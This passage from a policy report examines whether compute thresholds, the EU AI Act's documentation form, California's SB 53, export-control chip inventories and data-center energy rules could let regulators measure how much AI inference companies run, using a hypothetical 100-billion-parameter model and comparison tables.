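The larger the cluster, the more inference a report leaves undetermined. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. That is about 2.9 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, or 29 times the threshold. If the whole site were used for a single training run at 40 percent utilization, it would pass 10²⁶ operations in about a day. Developers with that much hardware will presumably train larger models, but they could also meet the reporting duty for one day's work and use the site as they liked for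 the rest of the year.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the site's chips and SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor as their users. Even a monthly breakdown of the site's training and inference would not show which company's models the chips had trained or run.

### How much networking inference needs

The rule's requirement for a fast network fits training better than inference. Chips that train the invented model on different pieces of the data must combine their adjustments after each round, and each set of adjustments consists of 100 billion numbers, or 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each. If the network is slow, expensive chips sit idle during the exchange.

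In inference, only the chips that share one copy of a model need fast links. Each of these chips calculates part of every layer, and they must combine their results before continuing. A common arrangement needs two exchanges per layer, so the invented 100-layer model needs 200 per token. At 50 tokens a second, each exchange and its associated arithmetic must take less than 100 microseconds.

Very fast links over short distances make this possible. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 900 gigabytes per second for the links between chips in a server, which is 24 times the proposed rule's minimum of 300 gigabits per second. However, these links connect only a small group of chips.

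For larger models, chip makers now build bigger groups of chips into single racks. Tom's Hardware describes a rack in which 72 Rubin chips behave as one accelerator, with 288 gigabytes of fast memory on each chip. The rack has about 20 terabytes in total, enough for a model of 40 trillion parameters at half a byte each, but with no room left for users' text. An operator could serve a model many times the size of the invented model from a single rack, then add more racks with no fast network between them.

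The connection to users can also be slow. The example cluster generates 5 × 10⁷ tokens per second, which at about four bytes of text per token is 1.6 gigabits per second, a speed some households can buy. Even if users sent a hundred times as much text as they received, the cluster's total traffic would be about 160 gigabits per second, still below the rule's minimum.

Many operators will install fast networks anyway, since they may want to use the same chips for training at other times. Some inference systems also read a user's text on one set of machines and write the answer on another, which requires moving large amounts of stored data between them. Some models keep different groups of parameters on different chips and send each token to the chips that will process it. A good share of large inference clusters would therefore probably meet the rule's network condition. But Epoch AI notes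 that some clusters of AI chips lack the networking to run the most demanding AI work efficiently, and these can still be useful for inference.

### Many sites below the threshold

Because copies work independently, an operator can also spread them over many places. Suppose a company installs 40,000 H100s in each of 20 towns. Each site has an 8-bit capacity of 7.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is under the threshold. Together the sites have 1.6 × 10²¹, sixteen times the threshold, and could run about 16 million copies of the invented model at 10 percent utilization. If no fast network joined the sites, the company would have no cluster to report. Dividing a large training run in the same way would be much harder.

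Sites of this size exist. The data from Globaia for September 2026 include four with the following capacities in H100-equivalents:

- SpaceXAI's site in Atlanta, 11,470
- CoreWeave's in Dalton, Georgia, 32,239
- a Microsoft site in San Antonio, 45,174
- Firmus's site in Melbourne, 46,488

None of the sites reaches 10²⁰ even at 8 bits, but together they have 2.7 times that capacity. They belong to four different companies, which may not have been trying to avoid a report. A company that owns a very large cluster would have to report it, so the department would know the company's name but would still not know about its smaller sites.

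In the same data, Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, China, has an estimated 213,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips, whose arithmetic Nvidia slowed to meet American export rules. Their combined capacity is 6.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 8 bits, which is below the reporting threshold. However, an H20 can fetch data from memory faster than an H100, and the whole site can fetch about five times as much per second as 50,500 H100s, a cluster that would just meet the threshold. When speed depends on memory, as it often does in writing tokens, the site could produce several times as much as that cluster. The American reporting rules would not have covered Alibaba, but an American company with the same chips would not have had to report them either.

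### How many sites now exceed 10²⁰

When the threshold was new, few sites could reach it. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading system in March 2025 could perform 2 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second, only twice the threshold.

By June 2026 such sites were common. Epoch AI published a table that month with the estimated capacity of each large AI data center it had found. Of the sites operating on June 11, 34 had estimated capacities above 10²⁰ at 8 bits and 25 at 16 bits. Google owned 12 of the 34. Both counts include the Zhangbei site because it was then estimated at about 130,000 H100-equivalents. With the later estimate of 32,000, the counts are 33 and 24.

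Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records growth at two Meta sites that the June table did not include. Los Lunas, New Mexico, grew from 100,000 to 134,000 H100-equivalents in late October, and Aiken, South Carolina, grew from 78,000 to 147,000 in early November. Both were already above the threshold at 8 bits and are now above it at 16 bits as well.

These are counts of sites, and the number of reportable clusters could be higher or lower. Epoch AI groups buildings that are usually less than 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network connects them. One site may contain several clusters, each too small to report. Less commonly, several sites may form one cluster.

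The estimates are also too rough to classify sites near the threshold. For most sites, Epoch AI expects the true capacity to be within a factor of 1.5 of its estimate about 80 percent of the time. CoreWeave's site in Norway, with about 20,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, has an estimated capacity of 1.005 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 8 bits, half a percent over the threshold.

Much of the world's capacity lies outside these lists. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the 86 sites in its database in September 2026 had 44 percent of global AI computing power. Researchers looked for the largest sites first, so much of the rest is probably in smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that data centers below 100 megawatts are harder to find and can together use a significant amount of power. A site with B300 chips can reach the threshold of 10²⁰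 operations per second at 8 bits with less than 50 megawatts, so some of the missing sites may be above it too.

If clusters keep growing, the uncertainty about how companies use them will grow too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system in 2030 will have two million chips and a capacity of 2 × 10²² operations per second at 16 bits. That system could run 20 million copies of the invented model at 1 percent utilization and 600 million at 30 percent.

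### Capacity as an upper limit

A capacity figure is still useful, because no cluster can do more arithmetic than its chips allow. At a full 10²⁰ operations per second, the example cluster could generate 5 × 10⁸ tokens a second with the invented model, enough for 10 million copies at 50 tokens a second each. With 8-bit numbers, the limit would be 20 million. The official could therefore reject a claim that the company was running 50 million copies at that speed on this cluster alone, without asking for more data.

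The limit would be more useful alongside a record of inference. Over a year, the cluster can perform at most 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations at 16 bits. If its owner reported 10²⁶ operations of training and 3 × 10²⁶ of inference, the total would be about 13 percent of the maximum. That might be normal, given how low utilization can be, but it would also leave room for much unreported work, so an official could ask for the chips' hours and utilization. A total above the maximum would show that the owner had made a mistake, counted at a different precision or left out some hardware.

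Outsiders can also estimate a cluster's capacity more easily than its use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that existing rules rely on companies' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to verify them. By contrast, Epoch AI can estimate capacity from satellite images, permits and companies' public statements. An error of a factor of 1.5 in such an estimate is small compared with the thirtyfold difference in output between 1 and 30 percent utilization.

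Regular reports would also show how fast capacity grows. The record for capacity at a single site doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026, by the same organization's estimate. Officials who saw a sudden increase would know that a company could soon run many more AI copies, even if they did not know whether it would. The proposed rule's requirement to report plans six months ahead would have helped, because a report that covers only the past can go out of date within weeks. The estimate in Epoch AI's log for Anthropic's chips at Lake Mariner, in New York State, rose from 59,000 to 293,000 H100-equivalents in a single update.

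A report would put an upper bound on a company's total inference only if it covered all the chips the company uses, owned or rented, and stated the precision. A report on one large cluster bounds only the inference on that cluster. If the company in the example also had the 20 smaller sites, its total 8-bit capacity would be about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations per second, 18 times the figure it had reported.

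## Whether later AI, export and data-center rules record inference

Since the 2023 American order, lawmakers have written more rules about AI models, chips and data centers, and some mention inference. The table compares them on the same questions. None requires a running total of inference. The European Union comes closest, because it asks AI developers to report on a form how many operations a model needs for one sample of inference work.

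| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | What triggers the duty | What companies report | Could a regulator derive inference volume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | In force | Placing a model on the EU market | On request: training compute, training energy, operations for one sample inference task | Only with a count of tokens as well |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | Risk report, with a description of how the model is used | No |
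| California, SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Safety plans, incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | Developing AI with listed traits | A ban and a pause, with no known count of inference | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Dead | Receiving AI chips abroad as an approved data-center operator | Chip inventories, some customer lists | No, only an upper limit |
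| Rule on chip licenses for China | Issued January 2026 | Exporting certain AI chips to China | Facts about the sale and the buyer's screening of customers | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House, January 2026 | Set by later rules | Set by later rules | No |
| EU data-center database | In force | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Owner, operator, energy and other indicators | No |
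| US survey of commercial buildings | In force | Selection for a sample | Energy use of the building | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act | Proposed | More than 50 megawatts | Yearly environmental impacts | Not unless the agency asks for a split |
| Data Center Oversight Act | Proposed | Operating a data center | Ownership, energy, water, costs | No |
| Permitting order of July 2025 | In force | None: it offers help to projects above 100 megawatts | Nothing about use | No |

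### The inference line on the European form

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document how much energy each model consumes. A provider that does not know this figure can base it on the computational resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides a form that companies that sign the code can fill in to show that they comply with this duty. The form has a line for the "benchmarked amount of computation used for inference", in operations, to at least two significant figures. The provider also describes the task and hardware the figure is based on. The form's example is generating 100,000 tokens on 64 Nvidia A100 chips.

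If the provider of the invented model with 100 billion active parameters generated the 100,000 tokens as a hundred separate answers, it would enter about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations. If it generated them as one continuous text, attention would add half as much again, and it would enter 3.0 × 10¹⁶. Both figures are correct, so figures from two companies are comparable only if the companies happen to choose similar tasks. The Act lets the Commission set a common method in a later regulation. Without one, the form lets the provider choose.

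Neither figure depends on how many people use the model. A footnote on the form explains that the energy used for inference depends on more than the model, so the inference line is limited to something that depends on the model alone. In this report's terms, the line records a kind of per-request inference compute and omits aggregate inference compute. The training lines, by contrast, record total energy in megawatt-hours, total operations, and total duration in both calendar days and days of chip time.

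The benchmark is still more useful than anything the American rules of 2024 would have collected. Dividing 2.0 × 10¹⁶ by 100,000 gives 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and half of that is the number of active parameters. The form has a separate entry for the total number of parameters, which can be much larger. A regulator who also learned that the model had generated 10¹⁴ tokens in a year could multiply that by the operations per token to get 2 × 10²⁵ operations. This estimate would leave out the computation used to process input, which is a serious omission for agents, but it would be far better than one based on cluster size.

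The token count is missing, but the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, might be able to get it. Signatories agree to supply "any additional information" that the office needs for its tasks. But the office must state its legal basis and purpose, and it can ask only for what is strictly necessary at the time. It receives even the form only on request. This arrangement suits an investigation of one company, but it would not easily produce quarterly figures for many.

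Requests now carry more weight. The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

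*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a recent survey of such laws, lists the EU's training threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code, and describes all three as "silent" on inference. This is right about what triggers a duty, but it overlooks the benchmark in the EU form, which covers inference once the duty exists.

### The dispute over energy figures

Whether the form asks for enough is still disputed in Brussels. It allows a provider to write "N/A" for training energy if a cloud or hardware company withholds the information needed to estimate it. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code seemed to exempt providers from a duty in the Act. The Commission answered that it could judge only whether the code as a whole was adequate. The member then went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, and the Ombudsman opened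 an inquiry.

The European Ombudswoman closed the case on October 8, 2026. The title of *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (European Ombudsman, 2026) indicates that she encouraged the Commission to meet the AI Act's aims on energy data. Her encouragement does not change the form.

The complaint applies even more strongly to inference. A provider may omit the energy figure for training only in some circumstances, but for inference the form has providers report operations instead of energy, even though its own footnote counts inference energy as part of "the energy consumption of the model". One could argue that the Act requires more than the form collects. Even then, the energy used for a standard task might satisfy the Act, so providers might still not have to report total inference energy.

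The Commission is also paying for a study of how to measure AI's energy use and emissions. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the study covers operational use and inference as well as training, and the Commission wants data on computational resources, electricity and hardware. The study could lead to an energy label for AI, but MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission lacks a legal basis for one under the AI Act.

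A label would probably help less than the broader study. Buyers use labels to compare products, so a label would naturally give energy per task, which doesn't show how many tasks were run. A measurement framework for the Act could instead require each provider to report its total energy use over a year. The consultation leaves both designs open.

### Training thresholds and heavily used models

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market, and applies stricter duties to it. The invented model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it would fall below the threshold. With a hundred million users at 3,000 tokens each per day, its inference would take 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations a year. That is more than twice the threshold, but the Act doesn't count inference toward it.

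The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk based partly on its use. The criteria include the number of registered end users, and the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Both criteria count customers rather than the amount of inference they run, so 10,000 businesses would meet the threshold whether they sent the model a few questions a week or ran agents on it all day.

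Models can also fall below a threshold because their developers rely on longer inference. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that samples many answers or reasons at length. The figures are illustrative, and the actual ratio varies by task. If it were close to that large, a developer could stay under both the European and the American thresholds by using more compute on each answer, and the thresholds would miss the models whose inference matters most.

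Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, object to compute thresholds on other grounds. They argue that risk depends on how people use a system, and they compare a few pickup trucks driven slowly by careful drivers with a fleet of small cars driven at 90 miles an hour by teenagers. Besides the drivers, the comparison depends on the number of vehicles and their speed, which for AI would mean the number of copies and how fast they work. However, the disclosures they propose cover the subject areas, origin, biases and age of training data, so a company could make all of them without revealing how much its model runs.

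### What developers must say about internal use

Two laws in force do reach internal inference, though neither asks for an amount.

In Europe, the duty comes from the safety chapter of the same code. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must send the AI Office a report before releasing the model and keep the report up to date. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires the report to describe how the developer has used and expects to use the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The report must also outline how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

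These are good questions, and developers send the answers to the AI Office without waiting for a request. But because the code calls for a description rather than an amount, a developer could truthfully write that its engineers use the model to write code and run experiments whether it ran a thousand copies or a million.

The safety chapter also requires developers to monitor their models after release. One of the eleven example methods it lists is logging and metadata analysis that protects users' privacy. A developer that chose this method would collect much of the data needed to count inference, but the chapter does not call for totals.

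California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal-use risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

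This duty is the closest of those considered here to a regular report on internal inference, because developers must report several times a year on their own use of their most capable models. A company worried about thousands of AI copies doing research without close supervision might well mention how many there were. But the law requires a summary of a risk assessment, and the developer decides what that assessment measures. If one company reported chip-hours, another reported tokens and a third gave no numbers, the state could not calculate a total or follow a trend.

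New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it close to California's SB 53, so it also uses training compute to define which models it covers and focuses on safety plans and incidents. Regulators are unlikely to learn much more about the volume of inference from it than from SB 53.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November article in Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. None of the provisions the article describes would by itself create a regular record of ordinary inference, but the new department might decide it needed one to find out which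 systems companies were running.

### Chip inventories under the AI Diffusion Rule

Export controls start with the hardware. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, contained the most detailed reporting scheme. The department issued the rule in the last week of the Biden administration. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which is now defunct.

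The rule would have required a license to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and for data-center operators the department had approved in advance. Every six months, approved operators had to report, for each facility in their corporate group, the number and type of chips, their combined computing power, and any chips lost, broken, moved or resold.

The rule measured computing power by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 8 or 16 bits, so an owner could not change the result by choosing a different precision, as was possible under the earlier American definition of a cluster. The allocation for most countries outside the group of close allies was 790 million for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

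With these inventories, officials could have calculated an upper limit on the inference that each approved operator's chips could perform. The inventories would have covered large sites and also small ones, which a threshold for single clusters misses. But officials would have had no figures on what the chips were doing.

Operators approved for only one country would also have had to list their current customers by name twice a year. A customer that rented two chips to run one copy of the invented model would have appeared on the list in the same way as a customer that rented 20,000 chips.

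The rule treated training and inference differently, and this distinction might have led to a record of inference. An approved operator needed permission to train the most advanced models outside the allied countries, or to rent out chips for such training to companies based outside those countries. It could rent out chips for inference and sell access to a hosted model. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce text, such inference would become prohibited only if the government placed equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States.

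To comply, an operator would have needed a way to distinguish large training runs from other work. It also had to keep compliance records for five years and open them to inspectors. An inspector might have learned which customers had trained models and for how long. Subtracting that time from the total would have left inference, small experiments, other computing and idle time lumped together, because the rule did not require operators to separate them.

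One smaller provision came closer to recording a cluster's purpose. It covered less powerful chips that companies could export to China and other countries under an American arms embargo after notifying the department. The exporter had to state whether the chips were meant for a cluster, how powerful the cluster would be, and whether it was for internal use by a company from the United States or an allied country, or open to others, for example through a cloud service. The exporter also had to give each chip's memory bandwidth, the speed at which it fetches data, but did not have to report later whether the buyer had kept to the plan described in the notice.

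Later measures have focused more on who can use chips remotely. In January 2026 the department began reviewing applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Among other conditions, the buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. Qualifying chips must fall below limits on processing performance and on memory bandwidth, which matters for inference. But the rule does not require the buyer to count what approved customers run.

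In the same month, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control access to restricted chips over a network as it controls shipments of the chips themselves. The bill itself does not require any reports. If it became law, the department could choose to make licenses for cloud access conditional on a statement of how many chip-hours a foreign customer used for inference.

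### Data-center rules that measure energy

Unlike the cluster rules, data-center rules measure the electricity a facility consumes over a year, so their figures reflect use as well as size. But all computing uses electricity, and the totals seldom show which kind of computing used it.

The EU has the widest scheme in force. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) set up a European database for data centers. They must report to it if their installed computing-power demand is at least 500 kilowatts, according to Arthur Cox's *Data centres EU consults on regulation for rating sustainability* (2026). A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a room with roughly 400 H100s would qualify. Reaching the American threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second took about 50,500.

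The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2024) lists the information required about a data center, including its name, owner and operator, its energy and water use, and the amount of data that enters and leaves. Data traffic is a poor guide to inference, even though each answer has to reach a user, because text takes up very little space. The example cluster with a million AI copies would send out only some 6 million gigabytes in a year. A data center that delivers video could send far more while doing almost no AI work.

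A second regulation will use the same data to rate data centers. The European Commission consulted on a draft in the spring and published the text in September as *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). In the draft, the energy class depended on power usage effectiveness, which is the facility's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. The Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026) required a ratio of 1.15 or less for class A, so a facility could use at most 15 units of energy on cooling and other overhead for every 100 units its computers used. The ratio does not distinguish between computers that are training a model, answering questions or waiting for work.

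The Commission presented the draft as adding no burden because it relied on data operators already report, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*. The law firm notes that these reports had already raised difficulties over confidentiality and commercial sensitivity. If operators resist disclosing a building's energy figures, they will presumably resist more strongly when asked how much computing each AI company runs there.

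The United States has less existing data collection to build on. The Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, surveys a sample of commercial buildings every few years about their energy use. In early 2024, it used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. Miners sued, and within weeks the agency withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. An agency could single out AI inference in a similar survey, but it would need a legal basis that can survive a challenge.

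Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act would give the same agency an explicit mandate for data centers. According to Edwards (2026), *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, operators would have to disclose who owns each facility, how much energy and water it uses, and which supply costs might fall on other utility customers. They would also have to report nondisclosure agreements with officials, the use of union labor, and whether the site is within 1,000 feet of a home, school, hospital or national park. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The required disclosures reflect the concerns of nearby residents, and none covers what the computers do.

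The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 mentions inference. Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced it in the House in June, and Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version the next day. It covers any facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses infrastructure for AI training, inference or deployment and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), operators would report the "full range of environmental impacts" to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The reports would be public except for confidential business information.

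The bill would therefore cover a building used only for inference, which the 2023 order may not have covered. Its size threshold is also similar to the order's, since a site with recent chips can reach 10²⁰ operations per second on less than 50 megawatts. But because any one of the three purposes triggers the duty, an operator would not have to say how the site divides its time among them.

A site that draws a steady 100 megawatts for a year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. The operator would report the same total whether the site spent the whole year on inference or trained a model for eleven months and served users for one. At a shared site such as Colossus 2, the total would be even harder to interpret because it would combine the work of three companies.

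The EPA might be able to close part of this gap without a new law. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology convene a group from industry, local governments and Tribes to develop measurement standards. The group could recommend that operators report energy for training and inference separately, and the EPA could argue that it needs the split to understand environmental impacts. Forecasts of energy demand would also be better with both figures, because inference grows with the number of users while training depends more on developers' plans. Even with separate figures, officials would need to know how much work each unit of energy produced, which depends on the model, the chips and how the operator runs them.

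The sponsors have already gone further than their 2024 version, which had only a voluntary reporting system with no size limit and no penalties. All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House, and Barragán sits on a committee that would consider a new bill.

### The permitting order of July 2025

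The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which President Trump signed on July 23 and which is in force, defines an AI data center partly by inference. Under it, a "Data Center Project" is a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load "dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation".

The wording avoids the doubt that the phrase "for training AI" created in the 2023 order: a facility built only for inference plainly counts.

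The definition determines which projects can get help. The order directs agencies to speed up environmental reviews, offer federal land and prepare financial support, including loans, grants and tax incentives. A project can qualify with $500 million in committed spending, more than 100 megawatts of added load, a role in national security or selection by one of four cabinet secretaries. The order does not require reports on how the finished facility operates.

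The definition also gives developers no reason to separate the four uses, because it joins them with "or." A company that expects to use 30 megawatts for training and 80 for inference qualifies on the total of 110 and need not mention the split. It would qualify in the same way if it later reversed those shares.

The order does create an opportunity to collect data on inference when companies seek federal loans or leases on federal land, because agencies often attach conditions to such benefits. The Commerce Department could, for example, require borrowers to report each year how many chip-hours went to inference and to training. Such a condition would avoid some of the legal problems of a general mandate, because companies could decline the benefit. But it would not cover operators that built without federal help, and it would conflict somewhat with the order's stated purpose of easing "Federal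 regulatory burdens".

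## Choosing the quantity to count

The European form covers how much computation a model needs for one sample task. The American cluster rules could at most have given an upper bound on everything a site computes. A designer has to choose between these quantities before choosing a unit. Per-request inference compute, the operations used to answer one request, affects how capable a model is, because many models do better when they compute for longer. Aggregate inference compute, the operations used to answer all requests over a period, is related to how many AI copies are running and how much work they do.

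Suppose the hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters writes a 1,000-token answer for each of a million people. That takes 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Making a million attempts of the same length at one mathematics problem and keeping the best takes the same number, but it may produce a solution that the model could not find in a single attempt. A record of the most operations spent on any one problem would identify the mathematics case but would not show the scale of the chat use.

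Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives the computation used in deployment, leaving out constant factors, as d × N × I, where d is the number of answers, N is the number of parameters and I is the number of tokens per answer. The computation per request is N × I, and multiplying it by d gives the aggregate.

### Why training thresholds cannot simply add inference

As Ansari's example illustrated, longer inference can make a model more capable while keeping it under a training threshold. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, made this argument earlier. His rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference improves performance about as much as increasing pre-training by 0.7 orders of magnitude. By that rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁷. Its training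 compute would still be below both the European and the Californian thresholds.

The rule is rough, as Ord says. The gains are largest in tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and in tasks that take people a long time. When Ord wrote, many techniques stopped helping well before such large multiples, though AI companies were quickly raising that limit. OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

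Ord thinks the obvious fix, counting inference toward the threshold, would run into serious problems. When only training counts, whether a model exceeds the threshold is settled once training ends, whoever uses it. If inference also counted, the same model could be below the threshold for a student who asks short questions and above it for a company that spends a week of computing on one problem, and the developer could not tell at release which it would be. Ord considers a compromise in which a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, applies to models whose later training lets them benefit from long inference, but that would make the rule more complicated and its boundary less clear.

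Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend counting inference anyway, and they mean inference per request. They start from a model that strikes the most economical balance between size and training data. The size of such a model, and so its computation per token, grows with the square root of its training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, they put the normal level of inference at about 10¹¹ operations. They then convert any excess into training compute:

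- Using 100 to 1,000 times the normal level saves the developer roughly a hundredfold in training. General abilities tend to level off after that.
- In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the normal level saves a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

If the developer raised inference from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ operations, a regulator would therefore treat the model as if its training had taken 10²⁶, which is over the European threshold.

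The baseline of 10¹¹ operations is roughly what a model of that size uses for one token, and an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁴. Read literally, the rule would treat ordinary chat as a thousandfold excess and put every model trained with 10²⁴ operations over the threshold. To be usable, the rule would have to specify how long a normal answer is.

Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that developers may not use heavy inference to avoid a threshold, because it makes every interaction more expensive. They also acknowledge that if mathematics and coding allow savings of up to 10,000-fold, regulators would have to watch hundreds of fairly small models.

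A single request is also hard to define. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish sequential scaling, in which a model reasons longer in one chain, from parallel scaling, in which it makes many independent attempts. A customer could spread a thousand attempts over a thousand requests of ordinary length, and none would look unusual. Agents cause the opposite problem. One instruction can set off from 5 to more than 50 model calls, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed method for companies to estimate emissions from the AI services they buy.

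Ord's objection is weaker against a record than against a threshold, since a record of use is supposed to depend on use. But a regulator who wants to know what a model can do with heavy inference can find out more directly if the developer tests the model at several levels of effort and reports each score with the computation it took. These tests would not require counting anyone's traffic, and they would not show how much anyone runs the model.

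An aggregate also would not reveal a change in effort per task. Ord points out that if a company uses 100 times as much inference on each task, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks at once. The company could move from many quick copies of a model to a few slower, more capable ones without changing its total operations per day.

### One deployment in six units

A designer can measure the aggregate in chip-hours, operations, tokens, requests, energy or the number of copies running at once. Suppose a software company has the invented model review a million code changes a day. Each review takes ten calls to the model, because the model stops to run tests and read the results. Over the ten calls, the model receives 10,000 tokens of new text and writes 2,000. But each call sends the whole conversation again, so the input adds up to about 100,000 tokens. Stored results in the operator's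 cache cover 90,000 of these.

If an H100 can process 2,000 new input tokens a second or generate 500 output tokens a second (40 and 10 percent utilization, respectively, at 16-bit precision), the new input takes about 1,400 chip-hours a day and the output about 1,100. If each copy of the model generates 50 tokens a second, a review involves 40 seconds of generation, and about 460 copies are generating at any moment. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, the work uses 3.1 megawatt-hours a day, excluding cooling.

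Three variations each change one thing, while the company still gets a million reviews of the same quality. In the first, the model has a fifth of the active parameters and runs five times as fast. In the second, the operator has no cache. In the third, the model writes 8,000 reasoning tokens per review, which the user never sees and the operator discards after each call.

| Per day | Original | Smaller model | No cache | Hidden reasoning |
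|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished reviews | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| User requests | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Calls to the model | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| All input and output tokens | 102 billion | 102 billion | 102 billion | 110 billion |
| Tokens without cached input | 12 billion | 12 billion | 102 billion | 20 billion |
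| Operations, without attention | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 × 10²² | 4.0 × 10²¹ |
| Chip-hours | 2,500 | 500 | 15,000 | 6,900 |
| Energy (megawatt-hours) | 3.1 | 0.6 | 19 | 8.7 |
| Copies writing at once | 460 | 460 | 460 | 2,300 |

An official who saw only chip-hours would conclude that the company had cut its use of AI by 80 percent when it switched to the smaller model. One who saw only the total number of tokens would not notice the loss of the cache, even though the chips then do more than eight times as much arithmetic. With hidden reasoning, the number of copies grows fivefold, but the company gets nothing more. The number of requests is the same in every case, but it would also be the same if the company stopped reviewing code and asked a million one-word questions instead.

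### Chip-hours and operations

Operators already have reason to track chip-hours, because cloud companies rent chips by the hour and companies that run their own must decide how to use them. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the Chinese company DeepSeek's published figures for a 24-hour period in February 2025. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, to serve its V3 and R1 models. At night, when demand fell, it moved servers to research and training. So at least one large operator can tell hour by hour how many of its chips are serving users.

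In benchmarks, the output of a chip-hour varies widely, partly with the speed that the operator promises. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that an H200 chip produced 982 tokens a second when each user had to receive 50 a second, compared with a peak of 2,965 across all settings.

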